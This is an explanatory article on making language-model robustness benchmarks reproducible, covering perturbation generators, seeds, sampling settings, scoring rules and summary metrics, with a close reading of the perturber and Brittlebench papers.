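# Making robustness benchmarks for language models reproducible

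## What a robustness score is and what reproducing it means

A robustness benchmark measures how much worse a language model does on a test when someone changes the questions in ways that shouldn't matter. The usual test gives the model a fixed set of cleanly written questions and counts the right answers. But people who use these models misspell words, double their spaces and phrase things oddly, so a score from clean questions may overstate how well the model works in practice. Some robustness benchmarks add a known kind of damage to every question, and others search for inputs on which the model fails.

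A robustness score depends on many decisions by the people who run the test, and papers often leave out several of them. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a document from the US standards institute NIST that was open for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

### One question, from start to score

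ARC-Challenge is a set of school-level, multiple-choice science questions. One of them asks "What best describes skin?", and the right answer is B, "flexible". *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which describes an IBM tool for altering test questions, reports an example in which a program simulated typing errors and changed the question to "Whaft best describeSS skin?" The options and the right answer stayed the same, but the model switched from B to C, "brittle".

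The edit to the question is a perturbation, a change to a test input that should leave the correct answer unchanged. The program that made the edit is a perturbation generator, and a template or another language model can also serve as one. The edit may still change the correct answer, so it needs checking. Tran had a second language model compare the two wordings.

The changed question then goes into a prompt template, the fixed text around it, which includes instructions, the layout of the options and sometimes a few solved examples. The model receives the whole prompt and responds under its sampling settings, which control how it generates output. A scoring rule then marks the response right or wrong. Tran's rule takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so the model doesn't need to write an answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) had the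 model write the letter of its answer instead. A model could pass an item under one rule and fail it under the other.

Finally, the score is the average over all items, counting each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. The average on the unchanged inputs is the clean score. For typos like the one in the skin question, Tran reports a mean change of −2.30 percentage points over 1,172 questions, a net loss of about 27 right answers.

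The harness is the software that builds the prompts, calls the model and scores the answers. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the decisions behind the harness. The protocol covers the whole set of procedures, from choosing items and formatting prompts to querying the model and scoring its output. A robustness test adds a perturbation to these procedures and has to run everything else identically with and without it.

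### Tokens, temperature and seeds

Before a model can process text, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model then assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

This is why a typo that looks harmless to a reader can affect a model's answer. The typo changes the sequence of tokens the model receives, perhaps to a rare one. The sequence doesn't have to get longer. In one of Tran's examples, extra spaces took a question from 7 tokens to 9, but in another, replacing "of" with "off" changed the answer even though the count stayed at 20.

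The rule for picking the next token is where temperature and top-p come in. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 50%, C 30% and D 20%. Temperature, T, reshapes these figures by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they again add up to 100%:

new probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5 the probability of B rises to 66%, and at T = 2 it falls to 42%, so a higher temperature means more varied output. Top-p excludes the least likely tokens. With top-p at 0.75, the software adds tokens in order of probability until their total reaches 75%, then draws only from those, which here means B and C but not D.

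Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, B in this case, instead of drawing one at random. The formula is undefined at T = 0, and software treats that setting as a request for greedy decoding. However, *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that output can differ between runs even at temperature zero and with a fixed seed.

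A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed and code produce the same random choices. A robustness test usually has two random steps that each need a seed: the perturbation generator picks which letters to damage, and the model's software picks which tokens to output. Fixing the seed for one step doesn't control the other. A fixed seed can make the generator's perturbations fully reproducible. Tran ran 63 rule-based perturbations 20 times under each of five seeds and got identical text every time the seed was the same, but did not extend that guarantee to the 16 perturbations that a language model writes.

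A paper can state its sampling settings in full in one line. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) gives temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, seed 42 and at most 6,000 tokens for every model under test. Some models, however, don't let users choose every setting. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) left the temperature of two models at the provider's default because Claude Sonnet 5 rejects the parameter and GPT-5 did not accept it through the interface used.

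### From answers to a summary figure

The commonest summary is the drop:

drop = clean score − score on the changed inputs

If a model answers 150 of 200 questions correctly before the change and 142 after it, its score drops from 75% to 71%, or 4 percentage points. Some papers instead divide the drop by the clean score (the score before the change) and report a relative drop, here 5.3%. The two figures differ more when the clean score is lower. In a table of code-writing models in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), swapping characters lowers one model's pass rate from 0.232 to 0.159. The table lists this as a drop of 31.58%, but it is about 7 percentage points.

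The drop is also a net figure. A flip is an item whose result changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between two runs, and flips in opposite directions cancel. Tran reports that confusable words such as "off" for "of" barely changed average scores, yet changed around fifty answers on each model. If thirty answers went wrong and twenty came right, the drop over 1,172 questions would be 0.85 points. The drop is enough to tell whether the model's average has suffered, but judging whether a user can rely on a particular answer also requires counting the flips.

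The second summary is the worst case over several variants of each question:

worst case = average over items of (the lowest result among that item's variants)

A model answers two questions, each in three wordings. It gets the first question right, right and wrong, and the second right, wrong and right. Its average over all six answers is 67%, but its worst case is 0%, because each question fails in some wording. A milder definition, also in use, takes the score under the single wording that lowers the overall test score most, which here is 50%. Romanou and colleagues use "drop" for something close to this milder version. Their main table reports the difference between the clean score and the score under the most damaging perturbation in a group, so a figure labelled "drop" may already be a worst case.

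*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) treats the worst case as a lower bound on a model's performance. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the worst performance over equivalent wordings was 9.38%, and the best was 45.48 points higher. The bound holds only for the wordings tested. Testing another wording can lower it but not raise it, so a worst-case score is hard to interpret without the number of wordings tested.

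Both summaries suit benchmarks that apply preset changes to every item. Brittlebench, for example, alters the questions of existing tests in the same way for every model, and scores fall by up to about 21% on average. Other benchmarks search for an input that makes each model fail. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, gives the example of TextFooler, an algorithm that replaces important words to try to mislead the model while keeping the meaning. A search may give two models different changed questions, and the result depends on how long the search is allowed to run.

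Searches usually report an attack success rate, the share of test goals for which an attack was judged to have succeeded:

attack success rate = goals with a judged success ÷ all goals

An attack that succeeds on 30 of 100 goals has a success rate of 30%. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an output counts as a success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the response as a function of the prompt and the system's configuration, including temperature and output limit, and then pass it to the judge. The prompt, the configuration and the judge are therefore all part of what the rate measures, as is the choice to count one attempt per goal or the best of several. They compare this to medicine, where nobody would accept a new treatment because its two-year survival rate beats the old one's three-year rate, and enrolling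 more patients would not fix the comparison. Comparing attack success rates, or drops, that are defined differently has the same fault.

### Three grades of reproduction

The terms for repeating other people's results are used inconsistently. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that the computing society swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". It now calls a result "reproduced" when another team gets it with the original team's materials, and "replicated" when the other team has built its own. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) nearly reverses this, using "replicability" for the case with the same data, code and model. It is safer to classify a repeated result by what the second team keeps from the first.

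In a re-run, a team feeds the frozen test set (the changed inputs, saved and published) through the same code to the same model under the same settings. Getting the same score shows that the published record is complete enough to follow and that the computation produced the number as described. It does not show that the changes to the inputs, such as typos, were fair or that the scoring was sound. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, point to a line of work on metric learning in which papers credited a new method with gains while also changing other parts of the system. Anyone who re-ran that code would have got the same misleading gains.

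Teams also need to decide beforehand how close two results must be to count as the same. ACM's definitions require agreement "with stated precision". Timoneda and Vallejo Vera argue that, because a model's output varies, a repetition succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results, so each team needs several runs. For a robustness score, this seems right to me only for variation that comes from sampling. The changed inputs in a frozen set should match exactly.

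In a regeneration, the second team reuses the recipe, meaning the generator and its parameters, but draws new typos with a new seed. The rest of the test stays the same. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) describes a near equivalent, the same analysis on new data from a similar source. If the drop is about the same, it comes from the recipe rather than from one particular batch of typos, though the result may not hold for other recipes. If the drop differs, the test may have too few items, or the published recipe may lack a parameter. Regenerating with the original seed tests only the generator, because it should return exactly the original inputs.

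In a re-implementation, a team tests the original claim with its own generator, prompts and scoring code, written from the published description. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) took this approach, deliberately avoiding the original authors' code, and argued that releasing code is not enough to make a result reproducible. Of the three kinds of reproduction, a successful re-implementation is the best evidence that a claim such as "typos lower this model's score" does not depend on a quirk of someone's software. It does not confirm the original figure, since a drop of 3 points or of 9 would support the same claim. Failure is hard to interpret because the claim may be false, the description may be incomplete, or the new test may measure something else.

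A claim can meet a higher grade of reproducibility without meeting a lower one. For example, it can hold up in a re-implementation even after the provider has withdrawn the original model and nobody can re-run the first test.

### Two teams, one model, two numbers

An invented example illustrates these problems. Two teams test the same model for "robustness to typos", and both get a clean score of 80%. On the changed questions, Team A reports a drop of 3 points, to 77%, and Team B reports a drop of 9, to 71%. Neither team reports much else.

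Robustness tests use "typos" and similar names for different kinds of edits. Brittlebench's default gives each word a 0.5 probability of damage, with a further 0.5 for each character. *Prototype Transformer* (2026) substitutes one character in one token. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) uses a language model to generate ten rewrites of each question and keeps five, and its instructions allow look-alike characters ("b3st" for "best") as well as accidental typing errors.

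The teams may also have differed on any of the following:

- Where the typos fell. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) confines them to the text of the problem and spares the instructions and format markers; another team might damage the answer options too.
- The seed, and how many damaged versions of each question the team made.
- Whether the drop is an average over those versions or a worst case.
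- Temperature, top-p, the output limit and any setting for how long the model reasons before it answers.
- The exact version of the model behind the name, and the software that ran it.
- The prompt template, and whether the scoring rule ranked the options or looked for a letter in the output.
- The number of runs. Repeating a test with nothing deliberately altered can change the result, and one run gives no idea by how much.

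Two teams can both get a clean score of 80% with different settings, and even by answering different questions correctly, so matching clean scores don't rule out differences between their evaluations.

Omissions like these are common. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) reviewed 286 software-engineering papers and found the exact model version in 16.43% of them. The papers reported temperature 131 times and top-p 29 times. Robustness studies may report these details more or less often. Benchmark papers also leave out such details. According to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), the paper behind SWE-bench, a well-known test of software repair, reports greedy decoding but gives no explicit temperature, top-p, seed or evaluation date.

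## Fixing the perturbations

In the invented example, both teams tested "typos" but may have sent the model quite different questions. The changed text is the first thing to fix because every later step of the test uses it. A perturbation generator has a name, parameters and a seed, and often relies on word lists, a grammar parser or another language model. Changing any of these changes the test, usually without an error message.

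### How one description produces different text

Changing only the random seed can change which words are perturbed. A toy generator, for example, draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each word and swaps the word's second and third letters if the number is below the error rate. For the six-word sentence "Which material carries electricity most easily?", Python's standard random-number generator gives 0.844, 0.758, 0.421, 0.259, 0.511 and 0.405 with seed 0, and 0.134, 0.847, 0.764, 0.255, 0.495 and 0.449 with seed 1.

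| Seed | Error rate | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | Which material carries eelctricity most easily? |
| 1 | 0.3 | Wihch material carries eelctricity most easily? |
| 0 | 0.5 | Which material craries eelctricity most esaily? |
| 1 | 0.5 | Wihch material carries eelctricity msot esaily? |

The error rate only sets the average share of words that the generator damages. At a rate of 0.5, it should damage three words in a six-word question on average, but with seed 1 it damages four. The choice of words also matters, because a model can probably do without "most" more easily than without "electricity". Over a thousand questions, these differences tend to even out in the overall drop in accuracy, but which answers flip still depends on the seed.

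Now suppose a second programmer also chooses at random which letters to swap, which takes one more draw after each damaged word. With seed 1 and a rate of 0.3, this program damages "Which" and "carries" and leaves "electricity" alone, because each extra draw shifts the ones after it. Both programs fit the description "swaps neighbouring letters in 30% of words, seed 1", so other researchers need the code as well as the seed to reproduce the damaged text.

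A perturbation rate can mean several things. Taken literally, Brittlebench's probabilities of 0.5 per word and 0.5 per character damage about a quarter of all letters, whereas a rate of 0.5 in the toy generator damages half the words, in one place each. Romanou and colleagues also list a minimum of one damaged word per call. Without that minimum, a three-word question would be left unchanged one time in eight.

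A perturbation's name can be as ambiguous as its rate. The catalogue of perturber, the IBM tool behind the skin example, has three entries for typing errors, and a paper could call any of them "typos". The first adds character-level typos. The second imitates how people mistype, with keyboard slips, doubled keys, phonetic spellings and missed spaces. The third has a language model rewrite the text with errors of its own.

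Changes of wording can also differ between studies, even when they have similar names. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model replace words with synonyms, which they called lexical variation. This lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 9.3 percentage points. In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues used a perturbation called lexical paraphrasing, which lowered the score of a Llama 3.3 model of the same size by an average of 0.83 points over six benchmarks, including MMLU. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the gap, but the edits also differ. Romanou and colleagues paraphrased the questions, while Kostić and colleagues also replaced words in the answer options.

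Some generators depend on external files. The synonym replacement in perturber looks words up in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. Other generators choose substitutes from an embedding file, which represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words. A new version of either file can produce a different substitute under the same seed. Updating a parser can also change the output. Kostić and colleagues used a parser to find the parts of each sentence, worked out which grammatical changes were possible (active to passive, for example), and picked one at random when there were several. If a later version of the parser analyzes a sentence differently, the list of possible changes differs, and so does the pick.

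When a test combines perturbations, their order can affect the result. In Tran's example, putting "hello world" in title case and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while merging first gives "Helloworld". Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of perturbations to MMLU questions for Qwen3 8B and found that the accuracy drop depended on which came first. Some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%. A test description such as "typos and extra spaces" is incomplete because it doesn't give the order.

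Templates are a slightly different case. GSM-Symbolic, for instance, stores school arithmetic problems with blanks and draws new values to fill them. New numbers change the correct answer, so they aren't strictly perturbations, and a formula has to supply the new answer. The test's difficulty depends on the ranges the numbers are drawn from, since numbers from 1 to 20 make easier sums than numbers from 100 to 999. Benchmark developers need to publish the seed, the ranges, the answer formula and any rules against impossible draws, such as someone giving away more apples than they have.

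Paraphrases from a hosted model are the hardest to repeat. Romanou and colleagues generated theirs with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A provider can change or withdraw such a model, and the same request may then return a different wording or none at all, even with a fixed seed. Kostić and colleagues used a fixed seed and a quantized copy of Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are stored at lower numerical precision to save memory. Their process is easier to repeat because anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but a second team would need the same quantized file and probably the same software. Kostić and colleagues also published the changed datasets, which is a much better safeguard than the seed.

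### perturber as a worked design

Tran's paper, from October 2026, treats the perturbation as a separate piece of software that doesn't run a model or compute a score. Every change goes through one call:

changed text = perturb(text, name, parameters, seed)

The output of a rule-based perturbation depends only on these four inputs. The software resets its random-number generators before each call and never uses the clock, and the seed defaults to zero. To combine two perturbations, the caller passes the output of one call to the next, so the order is explicit in the calling code.

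Resetting the seed before each call gives each question the same typos even if other questions are removed or the file is sorted differently. Many scripts instead set the seed once and then work through the whole dataset, so removing question 12, for example, changes the typos in every later question.

Fixing the seed creates a smaller problem if the harness passes seed 0 for every question, because every question then starts from the same sequence of draws. At a rate of 0.5, the toy generator would damage the third, fourth and sixth words of every six-word question. A harness can avoid this by computing a separate seed for each question from a base seed and the question's identifier, and publishing the rule.

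Users can run perturber as a Python library, from the command line or over a network, and a team working in another programming language would need the network version. To test reproducibility beyond the repeated runs described earlier, Tran compared library output with network output 378 times and found no differences. That total is consistent with running each of the 63 rule-based perturbations on six inputs.

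The catalogue has 68 perturbations in 11 families, but the 63 rule-based perturbations and the 16 model-written ones, which the guarantee of identical output excludes, add up to 79. The extra 11 match ten perturbations that wrap Brittlebench's own code, plus one that adds a persona to the prompt. Tran withholds the persona perturbation from the public release because the personas come from a dataset licensed for research only. This explanation is a reconstruction, since the paper doesn't give one, but it means that the 63 and the 68 are counts of different collections.

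Users can also check each of the ten wrapped perturbations against a counterpart that Tran wrote independently, by running both with the same seed and comparing the results byte by byte. Few robustness papers include a second implementation of their perturbations.

These tests don't cover future versions of the software. During development, the check on meaning exposed two defects in the perturbation code, which Tran fixed. Such a fix can change the output even when the text, perturbation name, parameters and seed stay the same. A benchmark should therefore specify the software version along with those four inputs, as well as the versions of WordNet and any other files the perturbation reads.

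### Brittlebench: design and drops

Brittlebench comes from Meta's research group FAIR and two universities. It builds on the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, and applies 15 perturbations in four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, dropped stop words (common words such as "of"), spaces around punctuation, runs of extra spaces, merged words and split words.
- Padding: quotation marks, spaces or newlines at both ends of the prompt, five at each end by default.
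- Augmentation: a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase added to the question.
- Paraphrasing: new vocabulary, new sentence structure or a free rewrite.

The main experiments use six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. A smaller selection of tests on Phi-4, Gemma 3 and Mistral models gave broadly similar results. The table gives the average drop across the six benchmarks, in percentage points, for six of the eight main models, with no solved examples in the prompt.

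| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 |

Each cell is a worst case, so it can come from a different perturbation for each model. GPT-5's word-level figure comes from typos, while Claude's comes from runs of extra spaces. Typos alone lower Claude's score by 4.28 points. Comparing the two models on typos requires the separate results in the appendix.

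Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to most models' performance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may handle rewording well, or that GPT-4o's rewrites may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. The second possibility is a good reason to publish the paraphrases, so that readers can judge whether the questions became easier.

The results are different when the model has to write something longer. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 37.20% to 0.92%. The model copied the damaged words into its code, with spaces in the middle of variable names, and the programs no longer ran. A user would certainly care about that failure, but it is weak evidence about whether the model understood the task.

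### The 12% and the 21%

Tran cites Brittlebench for accuracy losses of up to 12%, a figure from an earlier version of the paper. The version dated October 2026 gives a maximum average loss of about 21% in its abstract and introduction but still has 12% in its conclusion, and it doesn't explain the change.

The new figure matches the last row of the table. Llama 3.1 8B falls from 43.48% to 21.87% when quotation marks surround the prompt, a drop of 21.61 points, or about half its original score. The paper also reports a larger drop: with solved examples in the prompt, the same padding lowers Qwen3 8B's score by 27.34 points.

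The appendix of the October version contains a clue to what happened, because it has two tables of padding results with the same caption but different numbers. In one, Llama 3.1 8B has a clean score of 46.94%, and quotation marks lower it by 2.60 points. In the other, the clean score is 43.48% and the loss is 21.61 points. Qwen3 8B's clean score is 48.72% in one table and 78.50% in the other. The figures for Claude and GPT-5 are the same in both.

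In the table with the smaller Llama loss, the largest loss without solved examples is 11.92 points, for Qwen3 4B padded with newlines, which may be the source of the 12%. The clean scores of the open-weight models differ as well, so the perturbations can't be the whole explanation. The team probably changed how it prompted or scored those models. In the October version, the team reports asking all models for the letter of the answer, and some of the results look like failures to give one. Llama 3.1 8B scores 10.67% with solved examples and quotation marks, but a model that had merely lost track of the question should do no worse than random guessing, which would score about 25% on questions with four options.

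A citation of Brittlebench's headline drop therefore needs to give the version's date, the model and the perturbation. Two other headline claims are the same in both versions: that a single perturbation changes the ranking of models in 63% of cases, and that perturbations account for up to half of a model's variance in performance.

### Checking that the answer still holds

A drop in score shows fragility only if the changed question still has the same correct answer. Otherwise the model loses marks for answering a different question, or one that nobody could answer. Models that rewrite questions can spoil them even when instructed not to. Kostić and colleagues told their rewriting model to preserve meaning and technical terms, but in one example they print, it changed the correct option in an MMLU question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities".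 This replaced the name of his theory with a phrase that isn't the name of anything. A person who knows the theory could still guess the answer, but the item now tests something slightly different. Items like this one may account for some of the average 7.72-point drop they report on MMLU.

Romanou and colleagues count a perturbation as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps the information needed to reach it. Their main text says that a language model judged all types of perturbation, but the appendix describes only the four riskiest: typos, dropped stop words, merged words and split words. GPT-5 judged 100 changed questions for each of these on each of the six benchmarks, or 2,400 in total. It found five failures, so 99.8% passed. The failures involved logical phrases such as "greater than", relational words, mathematical notation and scientific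 constants.

If the 0.2% figure is right, spoiled questions explain almost none of a 9-point drop, but the figure may be too low. Three expert annotators labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and perturbation, and their labels agreed with the judge's 94.0% of the time. Since the judge almost always answered "preserved", the annotators must have found many more failures than it did to disagree with it in 6% of cases. The paper doesn't report the failure rate in the human labels. If that rate was near 6%, spoiled questions could account for a good part of the drop from typos.

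perturber's check asks whether the original and the changed text mean the same thing. A Llama 3.3 70B model compared 313 pairs, three times each, and the average rate of "same meaning" was 0.67 for the perturbations that Tran considers in scope, meaning natural changes that a real user could make. For changes that alter the content or add hidden instructions, the rate was 0.15. All the pairs came from only six hand-picked inputs, and Tran says that the results show the method working and don't validate individual perturbations.

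Brittlebench's 99.8% measures whether edits preserve the answer, while the 0.67 measures whether they preserve the meaning. If "What is the capital of France?" gains an opening phrase about how eager the writer is to know, a judge of meaning may well object because the message has changed, but the answer is still Paris, so the question would pass Brittlebench's test. The 0.67 also averages over very different edits. Formatting, padding and normalisation (for example, switching between straight and curly quotation marks) scored 1.00, and word-level changes scored 0.74. Heavy character substitutions and added personas scored low, as Tran expected. Rewrites of JSON schemas, which are formal descriptions of data, also scored low because hardly any of the six inputs contained one. Brittlebench's 99.8% covers only four word-level edits.

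Language-model judges can also accept rewrites that change a question's meaning. In one of Tran's printed examples, a model rewrote "What is the capital of France" as a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", and the judge marked the two as having the same meaning. A question that begins that way is unlikely to have the answer "Paris".

The judge can also err by approving pairs because they are nearly identical, and measuring the size of the edit guards against this. Tran measured edit distance, the share of characters that must change to turn one text into the other, and found medians from 0.13 for character changes to 0.52 for model-written rewrites. Romanou and colleagues instead compared the texts' embeddings and found an average similarity of 0.962. In Tran's data, embedding similarity correlated with the judge's verdicts, so it adds less independent evidence than edit distance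 does.

For a test with known answers, reviewers should ask, as Brittlebench does, whether the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged, because the score depends on that answer. People should check a sample for each perturbation on each benchmark, since an edit that is harmless in a history question can ruin a question about formulas. Romanou and colleagues keep their typo generator from changing equations for this reason. If the team removes spoiled items, it should remove the same ones for every model, and do so before seeing any model's results. Otherwise it may discard the questions that a favoured model got wrong.

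### Frozen test sets and fresh draws

A team can publish the changed questions, the generator with its seed, or both. Publishing the questions as a frozen test set is the most direct way to give two teams the same inputs. The set remains usable after a word list changes or a paraphrasing model is no longer available, and it lets teams compare results item by item. Brittlebench lists datasets among its released materials, which helps because its table of generator settings doesn't give a seed.

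However, freezing the perturbed questions has two drawbacks. Once published, they can end up in the training data of later models, by accident or because somebody wants a better score. Kostić and colleagues cite leakage of test sets into undisclosed training data as one reason to distrust benchmark scores. A model that has seen "Whaft best describeSS skin?" together with its answer can get it right without being any better at reading typos. A single frozen set also contains only one draw of typos, so a drop in score may be partly due to those particular typos.

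A frozen set ages faster if it was built by attacking particular models. Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE; Wang et al., 2021) collected such inputs for a set of language-understanding tasks, and PromptRobust (2023) applied adversarial edits to the instructions in the prompt. Both are older than any model in Brittlebench's main experiments. An attack keeps the inputs on which its target failed, so the target does badly on them by construction. A newer model may have different weaknesses, so a high score could mean that it is more robust or only that nobody searched for its failures.

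Running a new search against each model removes that advantage but makes the result harder to repeat. The search depends on the model's responses, so a small change in the model or its settings can lead it to different inputs. A team that does this should save every input the search found and report which model the search attacked.

A seeded generator falls between a frozen set and a new search. It can produce new typos on demand without using any model, but only while its code and files remain available. For rule-based perturbations, it is best to publish both the generator and its frozen output. A second team can then run the generator with the original seed and compare the files. If they differ, something in the software has changed, and the team can keep using the frozen set while it looks for the cause.

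Publishing several draws keeps the results from depending on one seed. Five draws of ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions produce 5,860 perturbed questions, so the perturbed part of the test costs five times as much to run as it would with one draw, but readers can see how much the drop in accuracy varies when only the typos change. If the budget doesn't cover five draws, two or three are still much better than one.

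Held-out seeds help detect models that were trained on the test. The organiser publishes some draws and keeps the seeds of others secret. A model that does much better on the published draws than on the secret ones has probably seen the published ones, since the same generator produces both. The secret seeds should be large random numbers, because anyone with the generator could try every seed up to 100. The organiser can also publish in advance a checksum of each secret file, a short code calculated from the file's contents, so that others can later confirm that nobody altered it.

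A held-out draw still has two weaknesses. Testing a hosted model means sending the questions to its provider, so the draw may stay secret for only one use. New typos also leave the original question recognisable. If a model has memorised the clean version of ARC, its clean score is too high, and part of the drop on the perturbed version may come from the model failing to recall memorised answers.

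A team should save model-written paraphrases whatever else it publishes, because it can't regenerate them from a seed once the model has changed. The file should contain the original, the rewrite, the exact model, the prompt, the settings, and any rewrites the team rejected. Kostić and colleagues made their rewriting model return the new text and a list of every word it had replaced. With such a list, a reader looking for damaged technical terms can find "Hierarchy of needs" in seconds, without comparing thousands of questions by eye.

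## Stating and controlling the sampling settings

Two teams can send a model the same changed questions and still measure different drops in score, because the score also depends on the settings used to generate the output. A team should state the temperature, top-p, output limit, number of samples per question and seed, plus the reasoning effort for models that reason before they answer. Even with these settings fixed, a second run can produce different text, so the team also has to measure how much the score varies between identical runs.

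### How each setting can change a drop

Temperature can change the measured drop in accuracy even if the model and the questions stay the same. Suppose a model chooses between answers B and C, and B is correct. It gives B a probability of 60% on the clean question and 52% when the question contains a typo. The table shows the results of applying the temperature formula to both versions.

| Temperature | Chance of B, clean | Chance of B, with typo | Expected drop (points) |
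|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% | 8 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 58% | 26 |
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The typo changes the model's probabilities by the same amount in every row, but the drop ranges from 0 to 26 points. If the typo had shifted the probabilities slightly more, lowering B to 48%, the model would have failed this question completely under greedy decoding. Setting top-p to 0.5 would give the same result as greedy decoding, because it would exclude C from both versions. Neither setting matters when the harness compares the probabilities of the options, as Tran's does, because it never samples a token.

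Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the effects of temperature and top-p on nine small open-weight models and three sets of mathematics problems. Average scores changed by up to 15% when temperature varied between 0 and 1, and by up to 8% when top-p varied. Higher temperatures generally gave better but less stable scores. The study measured only clean scores, so it doesn't show how much these settings would change a drop. But if a team took its clean score from an older run at another temperature, the drop it reported could partly reflect the difference in temperature.

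Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. In a robustness test, this is fair only if the team tunes on separate, clean questions. Otherwise, the team could pick the temperature that gives the smallest drop in performance. Using the model developer's recommended settings is simpler and leaves less room for this kind of selection.

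The output limit matters most for models that write out long reasoning. The software cuts off text that reaches the limit, often before the final answer, and the question counts as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that lower limits reduced scores, and that responses close to their limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong. If typos make a model reason for longer, a tight limit will increase the drop in score by cutting off more answers. Reporting how many outputs reached the limit on the clean and on the changed questions lets readers check for this. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how often models refuse requests, based its limits on the longer responses in a pilot run to avoid scoring cut-off text as a non-answer.

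Reasoning effort is a setting on some models that controls how much they reason before they answer. The drops that Brittlebench reports for GPT-5 apply only to minimal reasoning. With more reasoning, the model might notice a typo and recover, or it might have more opportunities to go wrong. Only a second run at a higher setting would show which happens. Higher effort also uses more tokens, so the output limit may have to increase.

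Averaging over more samples makes a score steadier, but some papers count a question as solved if any of several samples is right. Under that rule, extra samples can raise the score but never lower it. A paper therefore has to state both the number of samples and the rule for scoring them.

Published evaluations follow no common practice for sampling settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues list the settings that developers used to test 21 reasoning models on one set of problems. The temperatures range from 0 to 0.7, the output limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of runs from 1 to 64. The list gives no settings for one model.

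### Variation between seeds

The seed determines the random draws used in sampling, so a model's score can vary with the seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their nine models 20 times on each test, changing only the seed, at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.9. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on AIME'24 and AMC'23, two sets of competition problems with only 30 and 40 questions.

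The upper end of that range looks too high for a standard deviation. If p is the model's chance of getting a particular question right, and the draws for different questions are independent, then over n questions:

standard deviation of the score = √(sum of p × (1 − p) over the questions) ÷ n

The standard deviation is largest when the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, which gives 9.1 points for 30 questions and 7.9 for 40. An estimate from a few runs can come out somewhat higher by chance, but is unlikely to reach 15. Hochlehnert and colleagues list standard deviations of at most 8.9 points on AIME'24 in their main results. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. With a standard deviation of 4 points, the best and worst of 20 runs would typically be about 15 points apart.

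Seed variation is still a serious problem on tests this small, where one question is worth 2.5 or 3.3 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Three retrained versions of it, the Open-RS models, had reported gains of 10 to 15%. Over ten seeds, they averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%, which Hochlehnert and colleagues could not distinguish from no gain.

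A drop varies more than a single score because the clean score and the changed score both vary. If each has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, a drop calculated from one run of each has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.8 points, even when the typos do no harm. On a 30-question test, different seeds alone could easily explain why Team A found a drop of 3 points and Team B a drop of 9. Giving both runs the same seed helps little, because once a typo has altered the model's probabilities, the same random numbers can lead to different tokens.

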